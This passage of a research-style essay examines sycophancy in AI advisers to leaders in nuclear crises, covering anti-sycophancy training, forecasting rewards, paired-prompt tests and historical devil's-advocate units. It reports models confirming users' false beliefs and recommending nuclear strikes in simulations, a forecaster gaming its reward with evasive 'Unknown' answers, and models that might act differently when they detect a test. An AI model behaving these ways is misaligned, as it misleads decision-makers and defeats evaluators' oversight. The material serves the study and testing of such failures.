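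Training can also make a model seem less inclined to agree with users when it has only made the model surer of its facts. Yao and colleagues found that later training mostly changes how confident a model is in its answers, and has much less effect on how strongly a user's claim sways it. A leader's claim could still change the model's answer to a question it is less sure of, such as whether an enemy is bluffing.

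### Opinions that carry no information

Developers can also write examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer. They take yes-or-no questions with known answers, add a user opinion that is right half the time, and train the model to answer correctly every time. The opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so following it doesn't make the model more accurate.

A model can learn to agree with the leader if the leader is right in all or most of its training examples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic examples in which the user was always right and the model confirmed it. These models then tended to confirm wrong answers too, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Training on a military archive could have the same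 effect if the archive records commanders' opinions beside official conclusions that usually match them.

Fixed training examples also go out of date. Irpan and colleagues trained models on answers in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, ignored the user's opinion. Gemma 3 27B improved, resisting 73.0% of wrong suggestions, up from 67.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly more sycophantic, and its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

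### The same answer with and without the opinion

Consistency training uses the model's own answers instead of old examples. A developer asks a question without stating an opinion and saves the answer. The developer then adds a sentence such as "I like answer A" to the question and trains the model to give the saved answer anyway. With this method, Irpan and colleagues raised Gemma 3 27B's resistance to such opinions from 67.8% to 79.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 86.0% to 89.2%, with little change in general knowledge.

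Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) improved on this method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. A model can memorise saved answers, so they had it write a new answer to the opinionated question at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which saw the question without the opinion, calculated how probable each word of that answer was. Training then made the model more likely to choose words that the copy rated as probable. Across three open models, the share of wrong suggestions adopted fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method reduced it to 11.2%. The models would probably have got some of the remaining questions wrong without any suggestion.

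For a threat assessment, the pair could be the same intelligence file with and without the sentence "I am sure they are about to strike". If the model estimates a 20% chance of a strike without the sentence, training pushes it to give the same estimate with the sentence. But if worried staff have filled the file with alarming items and the model estimates 60% without the sentence, training will keep its estimate at 60% when the sentence is added.

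Africa and Mani showed that consistency training can preserve a model's existing faults. They applied two forms of this training to models they had made sycophantic, and the rate at which the models confirmed wrong answers rose by an average of 10.0 points with one form and 18.8 with the other. Only the second result was statistically clear. These models were often sycophantic even when answering the plain questions, so the training copied the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered plain questions well, which probably explains their better results.

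### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can instead reward a model for giving accurate probabilities. The model reads a question about a future event, searches the news available at the time and states a probability. Once the outcome is known, the developers score the forecast and train the model to score better.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of attack. A model gets its best expected score by reporting 20%. That report scores 0.64 if the attack comes and 0.04 if it does not, so its expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If the model reports 45% to suit a frightened leader, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.3025 + 0.8 × 0.2025 = 0.2225. If it reports 0% to reassure everyone, its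 expected score is 0.2.

Training on the Brier score alone sets w to zero in the earlier formula. A reward for correct yes-or-no answers would be much cruder, because "no attack" would be the best answer whether the chance was 20% or 1%, and the leader could not tell which.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on 1,028 prediction-market events, asking it about the same event on several dates as news came in. On later events, its average Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome equal probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model. The trained model improved both at finding evidence and at turning it into a probability. An adviser needs both skills, because an adviser that never looks for reassuring signs can report its honest estimate and still mislead a leader.

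A poorly designed reward can produce evasive forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 50,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. When they rewarded only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because doing so carried almost no penalty. An extra reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes has the opposite effect, driving forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

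### No outcomes to learn from

Nobody can train a model on the outcomes of nuclear attacks, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors about very rare events. If the true chance of an attack this month is 0.1%, a model that reports 1% worsens its expected score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The leader would hear a figure ten times the true chance, but the model would get almost no signal to correct it.

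Acting on a warning can also change the outcome used to score it. If a leader acts on a forecast of a 60% chance of attack and the enemy calls off the attack in response, the forecast looks too high even though it may have been right.

Any skill a model has at forecasting nuclear attacks must therefore come from training on more common events, such as border clashes and broken ceasefires. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how well this kind of skill transfers between ordinary question sets. They rewarded a model for correct answers and for accurate statements of its own confidence. On the type of question it had trained on, its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. On other types, the gap was 21 points, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

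Forecasting skill also transfers unevenly. Chandak and colleagues' training made the model's confidence more accurate on other tests of knowledge and reasoning. But training on open questions alone did not improve its answers to yes-or-no forecasting questions, and "Will they attack?" is a yes-or-no question. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested ways to correct a model's probabilities after it had produced them. On 3,208 questions from a different prediction market, the standard corrections made the probabilities less reliable, but a new method did not.

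*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from a crisis. The researchers gave leading models the news available at 11 moments early in the 2026 war in the Middle East, which had begun after the models' training data ended. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about ambiguous political signals, and judging whether an enemy intends to attack mostly depends on reading such signals. At first, the models also expected the fighting to be contained quickly. They had no special forecasting training, so the study does not show whether such training would have helped.

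Good forecasters may still be sycophantic. The questions in AlphaBet and in Chandak and colleagues' training described events but didn't include a powerful user insisting on an answer. Developers could add users' opinions to such questions at random and score the forecasts as before, which would train models to be both accurate and independent.

### Hiding the leader's opinion

Some safeguards work without retraining the model. The most direct is to keep the leader's opinion away from the model that assesses the evidence. An aide or another model rewrites "They are about to attack, aren't they?" as "How likely is an attack in the next 48 hours?" The assessing model receives only the new question and the intelligence.

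Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested something close to this. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that models became less sycophantic when they turned the user's statement into a question before answering it. Those models had still read the original statement, so removing it completely might reduce sycophancy further.

The leader's opinion probably sways a model more than the leader's rank does. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models that read a user's wrong opinion agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Hiding the model's answer from the leader would not help much. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), models told that only an independent grader would see their answers still followed the user's mistaken belief about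 as often as when the user would see them.

This design cannot remove bias already in the evidence, such as a file in which staff have collected only signs of attack. It can also remove useful information, since a leader who has just spoken to the enemy's president by phone may have heard something that no intelligence file contains. The aide should pass on what the president said but leave out what the leader concluded from it.

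### Making the model argue both sides

Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion is easier than hiding that opinion from the model, but less reliable. *SWAY* (2026) found that such an instruction reduced sycophancy least when users sounded most committed to their view, as a frightened leader might. A second method had models consider the question both as if the user assumed the claim was true and as if they assumed it was false. This brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to factual evidence.

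An organisation could require its reports to include a fixed section on evidence against the main judgment. The section might list signs that should have appeared before an attack but did not, with an estimate of how often each appears before real attacks and in peacetime. This could help, since people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved away from their first leanings after a chatbot raised points on both sides. But a model can always write something under a compulsory heading, so a leader can learn nothing from the mere presence of objections. The model must be free to report that it looked for specific signs of peace and found none.

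A second model could also argue the opposite case, as human devil's advocates do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested several forms of debate and discussion on people who began with either well-founded or mistaken beliefs, and found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models. This is a reason to let the leader read the arguments instead of having a weaker model pick the winner.

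In a study of legal disputes, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another weakness of debate. One advocate may win by raising a point that the other missed, which can improve the decision, or by presenting the same points more convincingly, which sways the judge without adding information. A model assigned to argue that no attack is coming will do so whatever the enemy is doing, so its conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and only the facts it raises can count as evidence.

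### When a model disagrees too much

Researchers have measured reductions in sycophancy on general knowledge, arithmetic and everyday debates, but for military work there are mostly proposals. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), by two retired US Army officers at the Army's staff college, calls for an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would make planners compare rival explanations and state probabilities. The officers argue it would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but they report no test. A model told to be sceptical might also have dismissed the refugees who correctly reported Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

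A model that always contradicts a frightened leader is as uninformative as one that always agrees. If a leader with good reasons to put the chance of attack at 50% mistook such a model for the honest adviser from the first example, they would lower their estimate to 10% and might stand forces down just before a real attack.

A slight overcorrection, which is a negative w in the earlier formula, can also change a decision. If the evidence supports 30%, the leader believes 70% and w is −0.25, the adviser reports about 17%. A leader who acts at 25% or higher would act on an estimate of 30% but not on one of 17%. *SWAY* found overcorrection in Claude Haiku, which moved against the user's view when the user sounded fairly or very committed.

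Perhaps more often, an overcorrected model just resists changing its answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models suggestions, half of them correct, that contradicted their first answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from a user and 27% of those from a credible source such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus followed users far less often, but each model followed the credible source only about 1.3 times as often as the user, so Opus was hardly better than Sonnet at telling a good reason from a bare opinion.

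Instructions against sycophancy also made the models less responsive to both users and credible sources. Disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models made those models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources as well. Sycophancy and useful learning seem to share some mechanisms, which makes it hard to remove sycophancy without impairing learning.

The damage need not be severe. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested its own training method on 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly, after which a user tentatively suggested the right answer. The trained models accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of these corrections. In a crisis, though, a model that rejected even a fifth of its user's valid corrections could miss something important.

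Leaders often mix evidence with opinion, as in "Our ambassador saw their embassy burning its files, so they are going to attack." A good adviser should raise its estimate of the chance of an attack because of the burning files, and ignore the leader's conclusion. In defining sycophancy, Li and colleagues likewise treat changing an answer in response to new evidence as legitimate. Training would need examples in which the user adds a fact and examples in which the user only sounds surer, with a penalty for getting either wrong.

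### What buyers prefer

A developer that solves these problems may still find that customers prefer the agreeable model, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. An official comparing two products in a short trial might also prefer it, since the trial would end long before any forecast about a war could prove right or wrong.

Some users want to hear disagreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who changed its settings to get more pushback, learned to ask questions without hinting at the answer they wanted, or looked for blunter products. But these users had noticed the flattery, and a leader who mistakes agreement for an objective assessment has no reason to take such steps.

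A government could require in its contracts that a model give the same assessment whatever the leader believes. The requirement would apply only to the official system, and a leader who disliked its answers could ask a public chatbot instead, much as President Trump asked Grok about Venezuela.

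## Testing whether an adviser bends to a leader's fear

Before relying on a model in a crisis, a government would want to know how much the model's estimate changes when the leader sounds afraid. Researchers have tested language models in many simulated crises, but mostly to see how readily the models choose force. That doesn't measure whether they confirm a leader's fears, because a model can be cautious about force and still tell a frightened leader that the fear is justified.

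### Models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which a model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day it chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, and ran each scenario ten times with each of five models.

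All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in that scenario rose from about 10 to 26. The models are long out of date, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the study's design.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran the same game with one small model, Mistral 7B, and adjusted settings that any user could change. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But the de-escalation instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt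 of about 1,800, which suggests that a few frightened words from a leader might raise the score, though Elbaum and Panter did not test this.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the difference. Because the models played leaders rather than advising them, the study didn't test whether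 they would agree with a frightened leader.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built two larger tests with the company Scale AI. The first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), gave seven models 400 scenarios, with different countries swapped in to make 66,473 questions. Some models recommended force far more often than others, and the models tended to recommend more escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

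The second test, from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 responses from eight models across 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Neither test has correct answers, because experts disagree about what a country should do.

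### A hawkish model and an agreeable one

These studies measure a model's own leaning. Suppose one model estimates from an intelligence file that the chance of attack is 60%, whichever leader is asking. Another gives an estimate of 15% to a calm leader and 40% to a frightened one. The first is more alarming and may be badly wrong, but its estimate doesn't depend on the leader's view, and a leader who knows its record can allow for its high estimates. The second would look more moderate in a test of escalation, but its higher estimate for the frightened leader presents that leader's own fear as evidence.

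No published crisis study appears to have varied what the leader claims to believe. The nuclear benchmark comes closest. Jensen and colleagues varied whether prompts included a sentence describing the situation as a threat to the country's survival, and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

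However, a threat to the country's survival is a fact about the situation that a sensible adviser might respond to. Raising a strike as an option hints at what to do without expressing a belief about what the enemy is doing. The benchmark's scenarios on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons do contain an official's opinion, but every version includes one, so there is no version without it for comparison. Removing the opinion from half of those prompts would turn them into a test of deference.

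### The same file, twice

A direct test gives a model the same intelligence file with two different requests, each in a fresh conversation so the model never sees both. The first request is "How likely is an attack in the next 72 hours?" The second adds "I am certain they are about to attack." *CheatBench* (2026) does much the same with forecasts on other subjects, such as whether regulators will approve by 2040 a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease. It poses each question alone, then with a line from a user who believes the event is likely, then with a line from a sceptic.

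Suppose the model's estimate is 15% after the neutral request and 40% after the leader's. The odds have risen from 15:85 to 40:60, a factor of about 3.8. Without any new intelligence report, the leader's certainty has raised the estimate as much as a report with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 would.

Odds are a better measure than percentage points because they show deference even when an attack seems very unlikely. If the neutral estimate were 1%, the same factor would raise it by only 2.7 percentage points, to 3.7%, even though the model would have given the leader's opinion just as much weight.

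The test also needs a leader who is certain that no attack is coming. Suppose the model gives this leader an estimate of 30%, up from a neutral estimate of 15%. The estimate then rises whatever the leader believes, perhaps because any mention of a worried government makes the file seem more serious. Only the gap between 30% and 40%, a factor of about 1.6 in the odds, depends on the leader's belief. *CheatBench* ran into this problem with a question about an AI investment. Every model also lowered its estimate for a user with the opposite financial interest, so some of the apparent sycophancy may have been general caution about people's plans.

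A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because models often answer the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every nuclear prompt five times. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Suppose asking again typically multiplies or divides the odds a model gives by about 1.65. With one answer to each request, the true effect of the leader's opinion could then be anywhere from a factor of about 1 (no effect) to 15. Twenty answers to each would narrow that range to about 2.8 to 5.2. The testers would also need many different files, since a model might defer on one kind of evidence and not on another.

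The two requests must differ as little as possible except in the opinion. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional country that could destroy its rival without any risk of retaliation. In a version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write the analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction contained no information about the enemy. Testers should therefore use several frightened wordings, because with only one they might be measuring the effect of its length or tone.

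### When the leader gives an order

Officials often give a model a task instead of asking it a question. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's answer follows the view implied in the user's prompt. A score of 20 means the answer moves a fifth as far as the user's view does, in log odds. In conversation, leading models scored between 1 and 28. When the user set a task that took a doubtful claim for granted, the same models scored between 17 and 70.

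These scores come from ordinary factual claims, but they give an idea of what might happen in a crisis. Suppose the neutral request implies a 50% chance of attack and the leader's request implies 90%, which is a ninefold increase in the odds. A model with a score of 28 would multiply its own odds by 9 to the power of 0.28, or about 1.85, which would raise an estimate of 15% to 25%. A model with a score of 70 would raise the same estimate to 45%.

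The test should therefore include orders such as "Draft a warning to the cabinet that an attack is imminent." The model doesn't have to refuse them. Botas and colleagues give an example in which Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign a user had asked for but corrected an exaggerated health statistic in it. An adviser could likewise draft the warning and say in the first line that the evidence supports a 15% chance of attack.

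Testers also have to read the prose, because a model can keep its probability estimate at 15% while calling the threat "grave and growing". Botas and colleagues had two other models read each answer and estimate what odds a person who wrote it would consider fair for a bet on the claim. These estimates broadly matched human readers' judgments. The same method could detect a memo whose wording implies a different probability from the one it states.

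### Facts that count against an attack

The file should contain some planted evidence against the leader's fear. Suppose one of its 40 items reports that the enemy has sent its reservists home, which happens before 10% of attacks and in 40% of peaceful weeks. The report has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so adding it should lower an honest estimate of the chance of attack from 15% to about 4%.

The testers can include this item in half the files for neutral leaders and half the files for frightened ones. If a model's estimate for the frightened leader is 40% without the item, it should fall to about 14% with it. If it falls only to 33%, the leader's fear has both raised the estimate and made the model give less weight to the evidence against an attack.

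Where the model puts a fact also matters, because a leader in a hurry may read only the first paragraph. Suppose a file contains six planted facts that point away from an attack. If the model puts four of them in the opening paragraph for a neutral reader but only one for a frightened leader, it has slanted its report even if every sentence is true. The KGB's London officers sent Moscow reports that were slanted in the same way.

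Some files should contain no disconfirming evidence, to catch a model that always adds something reassuring. Others should contain reassuring trivia, such as an enemy embassy going ahead with its garden party. A good report would leave out such trivia or give it very little weight, since an embassy might hold the party whether or not an attack was coming.

If the model can search for its own evidence, the testers should also record what it looks for. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical data under different labels. One task used 843 records bearing on whether an invasion would succeed, labelled as being about China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two unnamed states. The true chance of success was 58% under every label, but the agents were more likely to put it above 50% when the label fitted what they already believed.

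Some agents also searched more or chose different methods depending on the label, though the evidence was weaker in the invasion task than in a medical one. Yang studied the agents' own beliefs, not a user's. Researchers could use the same kind of log to check whether a request that expresses fear leads a model to open the folder on troop movements and skip the one on diplomacy.

### Complaints without evidence

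The *Pander Score* tests cover only single exchanges, but a worried leader may keep arguing. In a longer test, the leader would reject each answer without giving any new facts. If each complaint multiplied the model's odds by 1.4, its estimate would rise from 15% to 20%, 26%, 33% and then 40%. Each step is small, but after four complaints the estimate would have moved as far as it did in the original example, so the testers need an estimate after every reply.

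In half the conversations, the leader would then present real evidence, such as a satellite photograph of missiles being fuelled. A model that hadn't changed its estimate in response to the complaints should now raise it.

### Files in which the attack comes

A model that always answers 2%, whatever the file contains or the leader fears, would get a perfect score on the paired requests. Botas and colleagues warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test too. Some of the files must therefore describe the days before a real attack. The leader should be afraid in half of these files and calm in the other half, with the same split in the peaceful files, because a model could score well by agreeing with a leader who was usually right.

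Suppose attacks follow 20 of 100 files. The model that always reassures the leader by answering 2% would have an average Brier score of about 0.19, where lower is better. Someone who knew only that a fifth of the files end in an attack could answer 20% every time, without reading any of them, and score 0.16.

Escalation scores cannot show whether an adviser bends to a leader's fear. When Elbaum and Panter made their model less aggressive, they could not tell whether its countries had become wiser or had stopped defending themselves. They acknowledge that the game cannot measure whether a country achieved its goals.

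Testers can know the right answer if they build the files from chosen probabilities, much as Yang did with the invasion data. They might start with a 10% chance of attack, then include one sign that is three times as likely before an attack as in peacetime and another that is half as likely. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3 and then by 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%. Testers can then judge a model by how close it comes to that figure, so 15% would be a good answer and 40% a poor one.

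If the testers tell the model how common each sign is, there is one correct answer, but the task becomes mostly arithmetic. If they don't, the task is closer to an analyst's real work, but a model could reasonably disagree with the testers about what a sign means. Using files with and without this information would help separate errors of judgment from deference to the leader.

### When the leader knows something

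Some movement towards a leader's view can be reasonable, because the leader may have information from a phone call or private briefing that the model doesn't have. Li and colleagues set three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a shift towards it and a worse answer. In a paired test, the testers know the cue because they write the leader's words themselves, and they can measure the shift. They still have to judge whether the answer got worse.

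Suppose leaders sound this certain twice as often before real attacks as before false alarms. The leader's certainty would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would justify raising the adviser's estimate from 15% to 26%, but not to 40%. But nobody has such a figure for real leaders. The adviser also risks counting the same evidence twice.

The adviser can avoid both problems by keeping the two sources separate. It could tell the leader that the file supports 15%, ask what else the leader has seen, and explain how that might change the estimate. A test should accept this answer but reject a bare 26%, even though the figure may be defensible, because the leader could not tell that part of it came from their own certainty. Testers can also remove the ambiguity by having the leader say they have seen nothing beyond the file, so that any shift in the model's estimate is unjustified.

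Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried another way to separate deference from reasonable learning. They asked models for probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with a third person's opinion and with the user's own. They counted as deference only the extra shift that appeared when the opinion was the user's rather than a third person's. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and what different cultures accept.

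For GPT-4o mini, a third person's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.4, and attributing the opinion to the user instead multiplied them by only another 1.08. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, a third person's opinion barely changed the odds, but the user's opinion multiplied them by about 3.2. That would raise an estimate from 15% to 36%, close to the failure in the original example.

This comparison works less well for a head of government, who may know more than the third person, so a larger shift towards the leader's view could be reasonable. The model might also shift too far towards the third person's view, and subtracting that shift would hide the problem. In a crisis, a better comparison would be with a minister who has read the same reports as the leader.

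Deference can also improve an answer by accident. Atwell and colleagues found that when a model reacted too weakly to evidence, pressure from the user often brought it closer to the right estimate. Suppose a file supports 30%, the model's neutral answer is 15%, and pressure from a frightened leader raises it to 25%. The third condition is not met because the answer has improved. But equal pressure from a calm leader would lower the estimate to about 8%, further from the 30% the file supports. Testers should therefore judge the model on its answers to both leaders.

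### What a pass would be worth

The story of Stanislav Petrov is in models' training data. If a test describes a Soviet officer who sees five missiles on his screen in 1983, a model can answer "false alarm" from memory without weighing the evidence. Testers can change the story so that the remembered answer is wrong, for instance by having two radar stations confirm the launches. A model that does well on the original story but badly on the altered one is probably relying on memory.

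New scenarios can also end up in a model's training data. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues withheld their full set of foreign-policy questions because they planned to test newer models and worried about contamination, where a model has seen the test during training. Their 2026 nuclear benchmark is public, so other researchers can check it, but future models can also train on it. A government could publish its method and some examples while keeping most of the files secret.

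A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it infers that the test is about flattery, it might stick to 15% in the test and still give way to a real leader. Making the two requests in separate conversations hides from the model that they are being compared, but the file itself may look artificial.

Researchers have differed on whether to present the decisions to models as real. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model may treat a move in a game very differently from advice to a president.

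Testing can continue after the model is in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Software could sample officials' real questions, remove the opinions and send the neutral versions to a separate copy of the model. Large gaps between the two answers would show where the model was deferring to the official. Real questions would also be less likely to look like a test.

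A leader would use a model as part of a larger system, and Jensen and colleagues point out that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model they tested. A model that handles a balanced file well could still mislead a leader if staff gave it a file full of alarming items. Outside researchers cannot test a model with secret intelligence, so a government would have to run those tests itself.

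A model that passes all of 300 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. At that rate, an office that asked the model 50 questions a day during a crisis might get a badly slanted answer every other day.

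## Assigned dissent and other safeguards around the adviser

A leader who believes an attack is 70% likely can ignore a model's evidence-based estimate of 15%. Leaders have ignored human advisers too, and some governments have assigned officers to disagree. They usually did so after a surprise attack, so the officers' job was mostly to argue that things might be worse than they looked. A leader who already fears an attack needs someone who can also argue that things might be better than they look.

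### Israel's devil's advocates

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had judged war improbable. After an official inquiry, military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. Kuperwasser writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's memos went to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. The unit also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

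Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo, but few did. Kuperwasser, who had run the research division that the unit criticised, suggests that official assessments already reflected analysts' views. But some analysts may have doubted that dissent was as safe as their superiors believed. *Intelligence Supervision*, a book review from the Israeli security institute INSS, reports that the unit's influence depended heavily on how much the intelligence chief trusted its head.

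By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). Its head still concluded that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. He warned senior officials in writing on 21 and 26 September, in a speech on the 26th, and in a presentation to the intelligence chief on the 27th. Hamas attacked on 7 October, and the first known request from a senior commander for a sceptical look at the intelligence came that morning.

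Israel's leaders ignored a true warning that contradicted their belief that Hamas wanted quiet. In a crisis, the danger is often that leaders accept a false warning, but they too are dismissing evidence against what they already believe.

The warning could have been useful without convincing them. Suppose the unit's head would have given such a warning before three-quarters of real attacks and in a quarter of peaceful months. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise an estimated 1% chance of attack to about 3%. That is too low to justify a war but high enough to justify more guards on the border. Hanauer and Connell quote a battalion commander who said that an hour's notice would have let him put his fighters in position. Low-risk precautions are harder to find in a nuclear crisis, because the enemy may see them and become alarmed.

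A former Israeli deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, blames the unit's position. Its head answered to the chief whose work he criticised, and its staff relied mainly on finished summaries instead of raw intelligence. A model given only summaries would have the same weakness, because it could not detect what they omitted. The former minister proposes an independent body with access to all the raw data. Hanauer and Connell doubt that more resources alone would have persuaded leaders so committed to their assumption. Both views could be right, because better access improves the dissent but does not oblige anyone to answer it.

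### Team B

The 1973 war also surprised American intelligence. William Colby, the director of the CIA, wanted an automatic challenge to every consensus, and his staff began experimenting with a devil's advocate in January 1974. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the objections from senior officials. Some said that playing a role drives people to extreme positions, and others said that papers for the White House were due too soon to allow for a challenge. One asked what policymakers could do with the advocate's view except worry about it.

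A compromise proposed in February 1975 would have kept the advocate for papers where a mistake could have serious consequences. A senior officer would have followed each of these papers from start to finish, collected the views of other dissenters and reported in writing. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

The better-known American experiment took place in 1976, when the CIA, under pressure from the president's intelligence advisory board, let outside "B" teams compete with its own analysts on three questions about the Soviet Union. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and attracted little notice. The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and produced what Marchio calls a "lengthy polemic", which soon leaked.

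This third team is the one people usually mean by Team B. By its own account, its members were known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Such a team was likely to reach a sombre conclusion whatever the Soviet Union intended, so its conclusion was weak evidence. Its facts and arguments could still have been valuable, but some were poor. The team found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was roughly half that.

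In 2005 a presidential commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons recommended more contrarian analysis, but insisted that such analysis must not always take the harder line, which the commission considered a flaw of Team B. A rival team with a hawkish brief would be one more adviser confirming a frightened leader's fear.

### Scoring evidence against several explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that doesn't require anyone to play an assigned role. An analyst lists several explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

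On 3 October 1973, a CIA report passed on a Syrian officer's claim that his army was massing because it feared an Israeli attack. Syria attacked three days later. Troops would have massed at the front whether Syria feared an attack or planned one, so in Heuer's table their presence would not have counted for either explanation. Bridging equipment beside the Suez Canal would have been stronger evidence of a planned attack, because an Egyptian army that only feared an attack would have had little use for it.

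Experiments have given the method limited support. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues had people weigh evidence about an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no experience in intelligence work. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

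The scoring may be a weakness. Suppose three signs are each 1.25 times as probable before an attack as during an exercise, while a fourth is a hundred times as probable during an exercise. An analyst who counts the signs will find three against the exercise and one against the attack, but multiplying the likelihood ratios favours the exercise by about 51 to 1. Heuer did tell analysts to consider how well each item distinguished between hypotheses. A model could do the multiplication, but someone would still have to estimate the ratios and notice when two signs came from the same source.

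### Sincere and assigned dissent

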